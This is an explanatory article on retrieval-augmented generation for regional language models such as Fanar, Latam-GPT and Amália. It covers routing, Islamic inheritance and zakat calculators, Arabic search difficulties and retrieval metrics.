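# Retrieval-augmented generation for sources and recent facts in regional language models, and its limits

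## What retrieval adds to a regional language model

A regional language model is built or adapted mainly for the languages and users of one country or region. Like any other language model, it learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it answers a question by producing one likely token after another. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a collection or the web for relevant text and gives that text to the model along with the question. Regional models need this help because little text about their region exists online for them to learn from, and because their training data can end two years or more before the model's release.

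### Who builds them, and why

The Qatar Computing Research Institute introduced Fanar, an Arabic-centred family of models, in January 2025. *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the institute trained from scratch, and one with 9 billion, which it made by training Google's Gemma 2 further. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents the second generation, which replaces both with a single 27-billion-parameter model built on Gemma 3.

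Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026. According to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), universities, libraries, government bodies and civil society groups from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru contributed to it, and development cost $550,000. The model is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. According to a copy of its model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it was trained further on about 297 billion tokens of text covering 20 countries.

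A consortium of Portuguese universities and research centres built Amália, a language model for European Portuguese, with government funding and made it public on 1 July 2026. The model extends EuroLLM-9B, an open model for European languages. Sergio Goncalves (2026) of Reuters reported that Amália is a base on which institutions and companies can build applications, rather than a chatbot for the public. Whoever builds an application on it therefore also has to decide what the application searches.

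Governments mostly give sovereignty as the reason for these projects. "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu," President Gabriel Boric said at the Latam-GPT launch, and the Portuguese government's page *AMALIA* (2026) lists less reliance on external sources among the aims. The Qatari team treats sovereignty as an engineering constraint and runs every component itself. Even so, the current models of all three projects start from the weights of an earlier, more general model. A model adapted this way inherits most of the earlier model's knowledge and most of its gaps.

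The builders also want their models to better fit local speech and custom. Amália should write *comboio* for a train, where a Brazilian would write *trem*. A Chilean entrepreneur told AFP that Latam-GPT can recognise regional slang and idioms. Retrieval can help with facts, but it does little for this kind of fluency, which has to come from training.

### Why their memory is thin

Model memory is what a model can answer from its trained weights, without retrieval. A fact gets into the weights mainly through repetition in the training data. A model can probably identify the winner of a battle that thousands of pages mention in different words, but it may produce a fluent guess if only a dozen pages mention it. Boric gave the example of the siege of Calais, about which information is plentiful, and the siege of Chillán, from Chile's war of independence, which has had far less coverage (Euronews,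 2026).

The shortage is severe for Arabic. Abbas and colleagues report that Arabic has more than 400 million speakers but makes up only around 0.5% of web text, compared with 46% for English. That would mean about ninety times as much English as Arabic, but the ratio is rough because the Arabic figure comes from a 2010 source and the English one from recent counts by Common Crawl, an organisation that copies much of the web about once a month. Abbas and colleagues also describe Arabic material as especially sparse in science and engineering.

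Spanish and Portuguese are better represented, though by less than their numbers of speakers might suggest. Latam-GPT's backers estimate that Spanish makes up about 4% of the training data of large models and Portuguese about 2%, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). European Portuguese is only part of that 2%, most of which is Brazilian.

Developers can raise a language's share of the training data, as Fanar did by training its first models on 40% Arabic text, far above Arabic's share of the web. But the amount of text available is limited, and filtering can remove most of it. In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) started with 195 terabytes from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. After they removed Brazilian domains, duplicates and poor-quality pages, 5.8 billion tokens remained. They mixed these with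 roughly 100 billion tokens of other material, so the archive text made up about 5% of the last phase of pretraining. For the later training on conversations, they produced much of their European Portuguese data by machine translation and with Google's Gemma 3, which can write good Portuguese but is unlikely to supply facts it never learned.

*Local Knowledge at a Price* (Araujo, 2026) compared four models on CHOCLO, a CENIA benchmark of 104,847 questions about Latin American food, wildlife, geography, traditions and public figures. An LLM judge decided whether each answer matched the reference in meaning. Latam-GPT, which was built by giving Llama 3.1 70B further regional training, came first with 39.5%, compared with 37.6% for the original Llama model. Two newer models of less than half the size got 31.3% and 27.1%. On the hardest questions, Latam-GPT got 24.9%.

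Most of Latam-GPT's lead over the two newer models came from its base model, Llama 3.1, which beat both without the regional corpus. This may be because a larger model has room for more facts. The regional text added 1.9 points, so the results only partly support Araujo's conclusion that the corpus put the local knowledge into the model. Latam-GPT also scored lower than Llama 3.1 on a Spanish-language reasoning test, 45.8 against 61.5. These results come from one researcher's comparison with one judge, and CENIA released the weights without any benchmark scores. Although Latam-GPT leads on local knowledge, it still misses three questions in five, so it is unreliable on its own.

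Araujo suggests supplying the same curated knowledge through retrieval, so that any model could use it, but did not test the idea. Retrieval needs less text because a search can succeed with one good page, while a model has to see a fact repeatedly to memorise it. Retrieval can also use material that is hardly on the open web. According to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, the texts gathered for training Latam-GPT include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. A model will not memorise most of those court decisions, but a search system could fetch the right one. Retrieval still cannot help where no relevant text exists.

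### The training cutoff

Even a well-documented fact is missing from a model's memory if it is newer than the training cutoff, the date after which nothing is in the training data. Amália's card on Hugging Face, *AMALIA 9B 0626 SFT*, gives a cutoff of June 2024, two years before the release. Part of such a delay can come from the sources, since Arquivo.pt holds back its pages for a year. For Latam-GPT's base model, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B* catalogue page gives December 2023. CENIA's additional text may well be newer in places, but Latam-GPT's model card gives no cutoff for the model itself, and it lists difficulty in recognising outdated information among the main limitations.

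A language model's weights don't mark facts as out of date. If a user asks for the current minister of health, the model will tend to name whoever held the post in its training text, as confidently as it would name the capital of France. Retraining fixes this until the next change of government, while with retrieval somebody only has to add a page to the collection. Amália's developers recommend grounding factual answers in retrieved documents and trained the model to work that way.

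### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user in Santiago asks a chatbot built on Latam-GPT, in Spanish, how long Microsoft's cloud credits for the project will last. TeleSemana reported the agreement on 30 October 2026. CENIA had released the model's weights in June, so they cannot contain the answer.

The system first turns the question into a search query. People ask questions like "and how long does that last?", where "that" refers to something earlier in the conversation. The query has to include the missing words, so it might become the Spanish equivalent of "Microsoft Azure credits Latam-GPT CENIA end date". The language model can write this query itself, as it does in Fanar after a classifier sends a question about recent events to web search.

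The query then goes to the retriever, which finds candidate passages. A passage is a piece of a document, usually a few hundred to two thousand tokens long, that the system searches for and passes on as a unit. Splitting documents in advance lets the system pass on only the relevant paragraphs of a long report.

Many retrievers compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a separate model produces it in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding *q* and the passage's embedding *p*:

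cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.6. All three have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The retriever returns the passages with the highest scores. This is fast because the system has already computed the passage embeddings and only needs to embed the question.

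This first search is also crude. The TeleSemana article should score well, but so might AFP's launch report from February, which also concerns money, cloud computing and Latam-GPT: it covers the model's budget and mentions that CENIA developed a first version on Amazon's cloud. A reranker, which is a slower and more accurate model, then reads the question together with each candidate, reorders the candidates and keeps the best few. Fanar's search of Islamic texts, for example, goes from twenty candidates to four. Running a reranker over a whole collection would take far too long, so it processes only the candidates from the first search.

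Next the system assembles the prompt, the full text the model reads. It typically contains an instruction to answer from the passages, then the passages with their titles and dates, then the question. The first Fanar could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, and Fanar 2.0 and Amália can take in about 32,000, so an unhelpful passage may take the place of a useful one.

The model's answer gives February 2027 as the end date for the credits and names the TeleSemana article. Attribution means naming a source so that a reader can check the claim against it. In some systems the model cites as it writes, while in others a later step looks for a matching source. A source supports a claim if a careful reader would agree that the source states it. According to TeleSemana, the credits last until February 2027, while the wider agreement between Microsoft and CENIA runs for two years. An answer of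 "two years" for the credits could carry the same citation and look just as trustworthy, but the article would not support it.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced and named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Early systems, and later the first version of Fanar, ran one fixed search and answered from the results. Newer models can search again when the first results are insufficient, and Fanar 2.0 has moved in that direction with tool calling for multi-step tasks.

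### Three ways it can fail

The retrieved text may be wrong. If a user asks the same chatbot how large Latam-GPT is, the search could return the Brookings article, which gives around 50 billion parameters. That figure is out of date, since Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page lists the released model at 71 billion. A chatbot that repeated the older number would give a false answer while citing a reputable source that fully supports it.

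The retrieved text may also lack the answer. If the user asks on what terms a company may reuse the model, the TeleSemana article can't answer, because the memorandum it describes leaves licensing open. The model card does name a licence, Meta's for Llama 3.1, but a search tuned to news could easily miss the card. A language model that has only the article should abstain, meaning it should decline to answer because the evidence is insufficient, but it can always generate a plausible licence instead.

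Finally, the retrieved text may be accurate and relevant to the subject but not fit the local setting of the question. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared three search engines with four AI assistants on about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries, all too recent for the assistants to know from training. The assistants drew on less local and less diverse news than the search engines did. Even text in the user's language may be about the wrong country. A pupil in Lisbon who asks in Portuguese about university entrance exams may get a correct, up-to-date and properly cited account of the exams in Brazil.

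## Deciding which questions need retrieval

A chatbot built on a regional model can probably name the capital of Chile from memory. It needs a curated collection to find a court decision from Buenos Aires, a live web search to name the current health minister, and a calculator to divide an estate among heirs. Routing is the first step, which chooses among these methods, and a wrong choice can lead to a bad answer even if every later component works well.

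The simplest policy is to search for every question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this "always-on" design as easy to build but says it may reduce efficiency and accuracy, since the model gets extra text whether it needs it or not. Alternatively, a system can search only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A developer can estimate confidence from entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens.

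A model's confidence is a poor guide to facts that have changed, because it can be just as high when the answer is out of date. Sending every question about current office-holders to live search avoids this problem. Regional systems therefore have good reason to route questions by subject as well as by confidence.

### A separate classifier or the model itself

A separate classifier assigns each question to a route before the main model processes it. The classifier can be small and fast, and developers can test it on its own against labelled questions. But it usually picks a single route, so it handles questions that need two routes poorly. For example, a user who asks how much alms to pay on some gold at today's price needs both a live search and a calculator.

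With tool calling, the main model itself determines whether a question needs retrieval. It receives descriptions of the available tools and produces either an answer or a structured request, such as a search query. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model can then call another tool.

In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) tested how well the 9-billion-parameter Fanar model decides which questions need retrieval. They trained versions of it on general examples of tool use, then offered them tools not seen in training. One was Fanar's own Islamic question-answering service, which they tested with real questions from its logs. The base model trained on English examples called the service for only 25% of the Arabic questions that needed it, compared with 47% when trained on Arabic examples. The version of Fanar already trained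 to follow instructions reached 69% with English examples and 63% with examples in both languages.

These versions rarely called the service unnecessarily. Their main fault was failing to call it when needed, which users may not notice because the model can answer just as fluently from memory. Training on the service itself, with 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples in each language, raised the Arabic figure to 99%. The test questions came from the same logs as the training questions, so the figure may be lower for new kinds of question. Larger models may need less of this training. Still, a good description of a specialised local tool may not be enough for a model to call it reliably.

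Models can also make the opposite mistake of searching too much. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let nine models search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the share the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, and the cost per correct response doubled. Much of the fall in correct refusals came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. None of the others lost more than six points.

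For OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the larger models, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search. Accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while the cost kept rising. Limiting the number of searches is therefore sensible, though it doesn't help the model recognise a question that no search can answer.

### How Fanar's routing changed

Fanar 1.0 relied on classifiers to route questions. In *Fanar*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe its orchestrator, the software that passes each request to the right component. After a safety filter, the orchestrator sent religious questions to a component that searched a curated collection. It sent questions about recent events, such as "What is the weather in Doha", to a second component, and questions about well-known people, such as "who is Mohamed Salah", to a third. The second and third components both used a web search engine,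 so confusing them would probably do less harm than using neither and answering from memory.

A classifier also chose the language model. Science and reasoning questions went to the 9-billion-parameter model, and most others went to the 7-billion-parameter one.

Fanar 2.0, described in March 2026, combines classifiers with tool calling. According to Abbas and colleagues, a Gemma 3 model first rewrites the question to make sense without the earlier conversation. Several classifiers then check it in parallel for religious content, poetry or current events, and the orchestrator sends it to the matching specialist component. The platform keeps the component for recent events but drops the one for biographies. Its tool-calling loop also lets a model choose web search or another tool.

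### The nine routes of Fanar-Sadiq

Fanar 2.0 sends religious questions to Fanar-Sadiq, a system with several routes of its own. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fanar-Sadiq* that a single pipeline of searching and then writing doesn't suit such varied questions. A user may want the exact words of a verse, a legal opinion with its evidence, or a sum of money.

A question passes through two classifiers before it reaches its handler, the component that answers it. The first decides only whether the question is religious. The Qatari team trained it on about 2.1 million queries that a larger model had labelled. On 1,716 test queries labelled by people, it caught 92.4% of the religious questions (its recall), and 92.2% of the questions it flagged were religious (its precision).

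The second classifier, a language model, sorts the religious questions into nine classes. It returns a label, a confidence score and a flag for whether the question needs retrieval. If its confidence is below 0.5 or its output is malformed, the system instead compares the question's embedding with stored examples of each class.

The team tested this second step on 705 real queries from Fanar's chat interface. The table shows the mix of queries and how the system handles each class.

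| Class of question | Share of test queries | Main way of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rulings | 31.4% | Search of religious texts |
| General Islamic knowledge | 29.1% | Search of religious texts |
| Inheritance | 17.4% | Calculator |
| Zakat (obligatory alms) | 5.3% | Calculator |
| Qur'an | 4.7% | Verse lookup, database query or search |
| Supplications | 3.9% | Lookup of stored prayers |
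| Islamic calendar | 3.6% | Date conversion by fixed rules |
| Prayer times and direction | 2.4% | Astronomical calculation |
| Greetings | 2.1% | Language model alone |

About three in five queries belong to the two classes that use ordinary retrieval. Most of the rest need a calculation or the exact text of a known item.

The second classifier chose the right class for 90.1% of the queries. GPT-5 scored 89.3% and Gemini 89.7% without any examples to learn from. The differences are about six and three queries, so the three models are effectively tied. The result is still useful for a team that wants to run every component itself.

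### What happens to 1,000 questions

Errors at the two steps add up. Suppose the platform receives 1,000 questions, of which 300 are religious. With a recall of 0.924, the first classifier catches about 277 of them and misses 23. With a precision of 0.922, those 277 are 92.2% of the questions it flags, so it flags about 300 in total and wrongly sends about 23 non-religious questions to Fanar-Sadiq.

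The second classifier sends 90.1% of the 277, or about 250, to the right handler. The other 27 reach Fanar-Sadiq but go to the wrong one. Altogether, about 50 of the 300 religious questions, or one in six, don't reach the right handler.

This calculation assumes that both classifiers do as well in use as they did in their tests, and that the second does equally well on the queries the first lets through. The real result could be worse, because the annotators discarded queries on which they could not reach a majority, and those were probably among the hardest to classify.

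The example also assumes that precision stays the same, although precision depends on how common religious questions are. The published figures imply that about 36% of the first test's queries were religious and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the others. At that rate, it would divert about 31 of the 700 non-religious questions, rather than 23. On a service where only 50 questions in 1,000 were religious, it would catch about 46 of them and wrongly divert just over 40 others. A builder who reuses a classifier in a new service should therefore measure its precision again on that service's traffic.

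Classifying a request for a ruling as a general question does limited harm, since both lead to a search of religious texts. Sending an inheritance case to the rulings handler is worse, because the language model then writes an answer that may break the legal or arithmetical rules. A single accuracy figure counts both errors equally. It also barely reflects performance on rare classes such as prayer times, which had only about 17 queries in the test.

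A question can also get an unsuitable answer from the right handler. If the prayer-time tool cannot identify the user's city, it gives the times for Doha with a notice that it has done so.

### Lookup and counting

A user who asks for Quran verse 2:255 wants that exact verse, so embedding search, which finds passages similar in meaning, is the wrong tool. Fanar-Sadiq extracts the chapter and verse numbers from the request, checks that they exist and reads the text from a database. It also accepts chapter names and phrases such as "last 3 verses of Al-Baqarah". The answer uses the stored text instead of the model's recall, and a separate check covers scripture quoted in other answers.

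Ordinary retrieval also suits counting questions poorly, because it returns a handful of passages rather than every match. To answer a question such as "How many verses are in the thirtieth part of the Qur'an?", a small language model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database counts the matching rows and returns 564.

This method depends on the model writing the right query. With five similar examples in its prompt, the specialised model got all 62 test requests for verses and 70 of 74 counting questions right. The plain Fanar model, given the same number of examples, got 59 of the verse requests and 62 of the counting questions right. When the query is wrong, the database still returns a precise number, so a user has little reason to doubt it. Showing the query's conditions in words, such as "verses in part 30", would make some of these errors visible.

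### Calculators for alms and inheritance

In both calculators, a language model extracts the amounts or the heirs from the question, and ordinary code applies the rules.

Zakat on money is 2.5% of a person's wealth after debts, provided that the wealth reaches a threshold called the nisab. The calculator sets it as follows:

nisab = min(85 g × gold price per gram, 595 g × silver price per gram)

If gold costs $100 a gram and silver $1, the gold threshold is $8,500 and the silver threshold is $595. The calculator uses the silver threshold, so someone with $10,000 in savings and $2,000 in debts has $8,000 and owes $200 in zakat. Under the gold threshold, the same person would owe nothing. A fixed-rule calculator gives consistent results, but its designers still have to choose the rules, and this team chose the lower threshold because some scholars consider it better for the poor.

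Inheritance is more complicated. The calculator first gives certain relatives fixed fractions of the estate, then passes any remainder to other relatives in order of priority. Sometimes the fractions add up to more than the whole estate. Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026), in *MAWARITH*, give the example of 1/2, 1/6 and 2/3, which add up to 8/6. The *'awl* rule reduces them proportionally to 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8.

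If the fixed shares add up to less than the whole estate and no relative is entitled to the remainder, a rule called *radd* returns it to the heirs with fixed shares. Schools of law differ on whether a spouse shares in it. Suppose a man leaves only a wife, with a fixed share of 1/8, and a daughter, with 1/2. If the wife is excluded from *radd*, she keeps 1/8 and the daughter gets 7/8. If she is included, she gets 1/5 and the daughter 4/5. In disputed cases like this, Fanar-Sadiq shows the results side by side, so a user can take the disagreement to a scholar instead of receiving one view as settled law.

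Retrieval alone would not handle inheritance cases well, because it can supply the text of a rule but the model still has to apply several rules in the right order. Bouchekif and colleagues tested six language models on Arabic inheritance cases, giving credit for intermediate steps as well as final answers. A commercial model scored about 90%, while every open model scored below 50%. A calculator would therefore most help the smaller open models that many regional systems depend on.

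The Qatari team compared its inheritance calculator's results with legal opinions published on the website IslamWeb. With GPT-5 as the judge, the results matched in 802 of 883 cases (90.8%). A second run with a different setup for extracting and judging the cases gave 84.5%. The gap shows how much the measured accuracy depends on turning ordinary language into a list of heirs and on judging the result.

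### Results on five benchmarks

Abbas and colleagues then compared the full Fanar-Sadiq system with other models on five benchmarks. The first three in the table are multiple-choice tests, and the last two ask for written answers, which GPT-4.1 graded. All figures are the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Plain Fanar (27B) | Fanar-Sadiq | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PalmX (Islamic culture) | 72.5 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
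| QIAS (inheritance) | 63.5 | 72.2 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| IslamTrust (ethics) | 83.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| IslamicFaithQA (short factual answers) | 48.2 | 65.4 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| FatwaQA (legal opinions) | 44.5 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Average | 62.4 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

Fanar-Sadiq scored 14.1 points higher on average than the plain Fanar model and came close to much stronger proprietary models. Without the inheritance test, it would have led Gemini 3 Pro by 77.6 to 75.9. It improved most over plain Fanar on the two tests with written answers, where a model can't choose from a few options.

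Abbas and colleagues take these results as support for routing by type of question. However, the other models had no retrieval, tools or web search, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all the parts of Fanar-Sadiq. A system that sent every question through the same religious search might have achieved much of the gain. The results also don't show how well Gemini 3 Pro would do with the same collection and calculators.

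A builder could measure the effect of routing by changing only the router and keeping the model and all the handlers fixed. One version would send everything to general retrieval, another would use the automatic classifier, and a third would use labels assigned by people. Comparing the first two would show how much routing contributes, while comparing the second and third would show how much the classifier's errors reduce performance.

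Surprisingly, Fanar-Sadiq's smallest gain over plain Fanar was on inheritance questions, even though it has a calculator built for them. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format is partly responsible, because the system has to match a correct calculation to one of the options.

A question reproduced in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (2025) shows how that could happen. A man leaves a wife, both parents, a son, a daughter and some more distant relatives, and the question asks how many shares the father receives. The father's fraction is 1/6, which is 4 shares if the estate is divided into 24 parts. But the son and daughter must then split 13 parts two to one, which doesn't give whole numbers, so the usual method divides the estate into 72 parts and gives the father 12. Both 4 and 12 are among the six options, so a system that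 knows only the fraction could easily choose the wrong one.

This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark scores don't test it. The classifier may also have sent some questions to the wrong handler, or the model may have misread the list of heirs before the calculator ran. A log of the chosen handler, the extracted heirs, the calculated fractions and the final option would show where each error began. If most of the fractions were correct, the remedy would be to match them to the answer options more accurately.

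## Building and searching a collection in the regional language

Once the router has sent a question to a text collection, the answer depends on settings the builder chose in advance. Fanar 1.0 is a good example because Abbas and colleagues published most of the settings for its religious collection. The system narrows twenty candidate passages to four and ignores any passage whose similarity to the question is below a set threshold.

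| Setting | Fanar 1.0 | Cost of a higher value | Cost of a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage length | Up to 2,048 tokens | Several topics share one embedding | A rule may lose its conditions |
| Overlap between passages | 50 tokens | More duplicate text | More sentences cut in two |
| Candidates | 20 | Slower, dearer reranking | More answers lost before reranking |
| Similarity threshold | Tuned on test questions | Useful passages dropped | Irrelevant passages let in |
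| Passages kept | 4 | Less room and more distraction | Less evidence |

The team tuned these settings on religious test questions, so they may not suit a collection of, say, labour law.

### What to include

A curated collection like Fanar's covers less than the open web, but users are more likely to accept its sources. Abbas and colleagues describe a collection of more than 500,000 documents behind Fanar-Sadiq, including the Qur'an, six major collections of hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds), classical law, recent legal opinions and scholarly articles. Copies of one text could fill the whole candidate list in a collection that large, so the system removes duplicates and can require a variety of sources. It also stores each passage's author, category, language and web address for use in citations.

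The text the system searches can differ from the text the model reads. Eltanbouly and Rashwani (2026), in *Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary*, built a collection from a dictionary that traces Arabic words across more than ten centuries. The collection has 198,346 documents, each containing one dictionary entry. The searchable part of each document contains the word, its root, its meaning and a quotation that uses it. Dates, authors and sources could cause misleading matches, so the system leaves them out of the search and gives them to the model afterwards.

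### Splitting documents

An embedding has the same number of values however long the passage is. A 2,048-token passage about fasting might cover illness, travel and pregnancy, and a question about travel alone will match it less closely than it would a short passage on travel. But a short passage may state a ruling and leave out the exceptions in the next paragraph, which is a good reason to prefer long passages for law and religion.

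Fanar's overlap between chunks repeats only about 2% of the text. This can preserve a sentence that crosses a boundary, but not a whole argument. The system also tries to split text at the ends of paragraphs or lines.

*Optimizing RAG Pipelines for Arabic* (Alsubhi, Alahmadi and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of splitting text on six Arabic datasets, using an overall score for the retrieved text and the answers. Splitting at sentence ends averaged 74.8, compared with 69.4 for fixed lengths, 69.1 for a method that tries paragraph breaks first, and 66.9 for grouping sentences by meaning. Nearly all of that lead comes from a score of 80.5 on one dataset, QA4MRE, but in the paper's later tests, which also split at sentence ends, none of the six embedding models scored above 51 on that dataset. Without QA4MRE, the three simpler methods average between 73.2 and 73.6, so the choice among them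 hardly matters. Grouping by meaning averages 70.1 and takes the most computing.

The same token limit also covers different amounts of text in different languages. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of neighbouring symbols, which suits English better than Arabic. Abbas and colleagues found that this method splits *al-Rahman* ("the Merciful") into a meaningless fragment and *min*, a common but unrelated word. For their 7-billion-parameter model, they built a tokeniser that does not merge symbols across the boundaries between a word's meaningful parts.

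A 2,048-token passage holds about 1,365 words if the tokeniser uses 1.5 tokens per word, but about 680 if it uses three. The embedding model has its own tokeniser and its own limit. Nomic Embed v2, one of the models in the Doha study, accepts only 512 tokens, so three-quarters of a full Fanar-sized passage would not fit. A builder should check that limit before choosing a passage length, because some software cuts off the excess without warning.

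### Measuring a search

Recall at *k* is the share of a question's relevant passages that appear in the top *k* results, averaged over all questions. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the highest-ranked relevant passage. A question scores 1 if that passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and MRR is the average of these scores.

Suppose a builder tests a search on three questions and looks at the top four results, the number that Fanar keeps:

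| Question | Ranks of the relevant passages | Recall at 4 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| B | 2 and 9 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.28 |

Recall at 20 is 1, because all four relevant passages are among the first twenty results. A perfect reranker could therefore raise both averages to 1. If the search fetched only five candidates, no reranker could recover the passage for question C.

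Recall at 5 and MRR can differ widely. Al-Rasheed, Al Muaddi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating RAG Pipelines for Arabic Lexical Information Retrieval*, searched a dictionary of over 88,000 words. Their best embedding model reached a recall at 5 of 0.88 but an MRR of 0.48. That recall may be good enough for a chatbot whose model reads five entries. An app that showed only the top entry would be right at most 48% of the time, because MRR cannot be lower than the share of questions with a relevant result in first place.

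### Why exact matching misses Arabic text

Keyword search compares words instead of embeddings. The usual method, BM25, gives a passage this score:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*avg))

The sum runs over the words *t* in the question. IDF is higher for rare words, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and *L* / *L*avg compares the passage's length with the average. The constants *k*₁ and *b* control how much repetition and length affect the score. If a word does not occur in the passage in exactly the same form, *f* is zero and the word adds nothing to the score.

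This is a problem in Arabic, which forms words by fitting a root, usually three consonants, into patterns of vowels and other letters. The root *k-t-b* has to do with writing. Most Arabic text also omits the diacritics, the small marks that show short vowels. Here is what a search for *kutub* ("books") would find without any further processing:

| Word | Meaning | Usual spelling | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
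| *kutub* | books | كتب (ktb) | Yes |
| *kataba* | he wrote | كتب (ktb) | Yes, wrongly |
| *kitāb* | book | كتاب (ktab) | No |
| *al-kitāb* | the book | الكتاب (alktab) | No |
| *maktaba* | library | مكتبة (mktba) | No |
| *kātib* | writer | كاتب (katb) | No |

A passage about "the book" is probably relevant to a question about "books", but the search misses it. Stripping prefixes and suffixes would match *al-kitāb* ("the book") with *kitāb* ("book"), but not with *kutub* ("books"), because the plural changes inside the word. Reducing every word to its root would match all three, but it would also return passages about libraries and writers, because those words share the same root.

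Diacritics cause trouble for embeddings as well. In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested search on classical Arabic poetry, much of which has diacritics that users leave out. Removing the diacritics raised recall at 5 by 27 to 47 percentage points for the three embedding models they checked. Merging variant spellings of certain letters, another standard step, lowered recall by 2 to 9 points, so they did this only for BM25. A system that uses both embeddings and BM25 should prepare the text separately for each.

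Dialects make it harder to match questions with documents. Official documents use Modern Standard Arabic, which is nobody's native language, while people may type as they speak. "I want" is *urīd* in the standard language, *ʿāyiz* or *ʿāwiz* in Egypt and *biddī* in Lebanon. Dialectal Arabic also has no spelling standard, as Abbas and colleagues note in their account of Fanar 2.0, so even two Egyptians may spell the same word differently. *Enhanced Arabic Text Retrieval with Attentive Relevance Scoring* (2025) lists the mix of dialects among the main difficulties for conventional retrieval. One remedy is to have a language model rewrite the question in the standard language before the search, but this risks losing a local term that has no exact equivalent.

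### Keyword search, embeddings or both

Despite these problems, keyword search can outperform embedding models. Eltanbouly and Rashwani compared BM25 with four embedding models on 1,000 dictionary questions. BM25 had the highest recall at 10 (0.586), ahead of the best embedding model (0.531). Most of the questions contained the exact word or root to look up, and the system gave that word extra weight. However, the embedding model Arctic Embed 2.0 had a higher MRR than BM25 (0.736 against 0.677).

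Zouak and colleagues showed that the wording of a question strongly affects how often BM25 finds the right poem. They wrote 244 questions as if from readers who half-remembered a poem, and 258 that mostly described a poem in other words. BM25 put the right poem in the top five for 74.6% of the half-remembered ones, about the same as the best embedding model's 71.7%. For the descriptions, BM25 scored 39.2% and the embedding model 74.8%. Because the two sets came from different collections of poems, the researchers also edited questions within one set. Adding half a verse from the target poem to questions that quoted none raised BM25's score by 37.8 points and the embedding model's by between 12.8 and 23.2.

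Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results. Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to do this because it needs only the ranks, so it doesn't matter that BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

A passage that comes first in the keyword results and thirtieth in the embedding results scores 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275. A passage that comes fifth in both lists scores 2/65 = 0.0308, so it ranks higher.

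Hybrid search can make retrieval worse, though builders often treat it as the safe choice. Adding BM25 to the best embedding model raised recall at 5 from 71.7% to 83.6% on the half-remembered poems but lowered it from 74.8% to 61.6% on the descriptions. Zouak and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, so the results don't show how often real users quote a text rather than describe it. A builder can estimate this by sampling logged questions and counting how many share three consecutive words with the passage that answers them.

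Another option is to search a plain explanation of each text. When Zouak and colleagues replaced the verses in the index with explanations written by a language model, the best embedding model's recall on the descriptions rose from 74.8% to 93.0%. BM25's recall on the half-remembered poems fell from 74.6% to 35.7%, because the index no longer contained the remembered words. Merging results from the verse and explanation indexes gave smaller gains, but on both sets. In a manual check, 8% of the explanations misread the verse, so a system should use them only to find the original and not pass them to the model as evidence.

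### Choosing an embedding model

A multilingual embedding model can search a regional-language collection better than a model made for that language. Alsubhi and colleagues compared four multilingual embedding models with two Arabic ones. The multilingual BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-large had the highest overall scores, 71.0 and 70.3, while the Arabic models scored 66.5 and 45.9.

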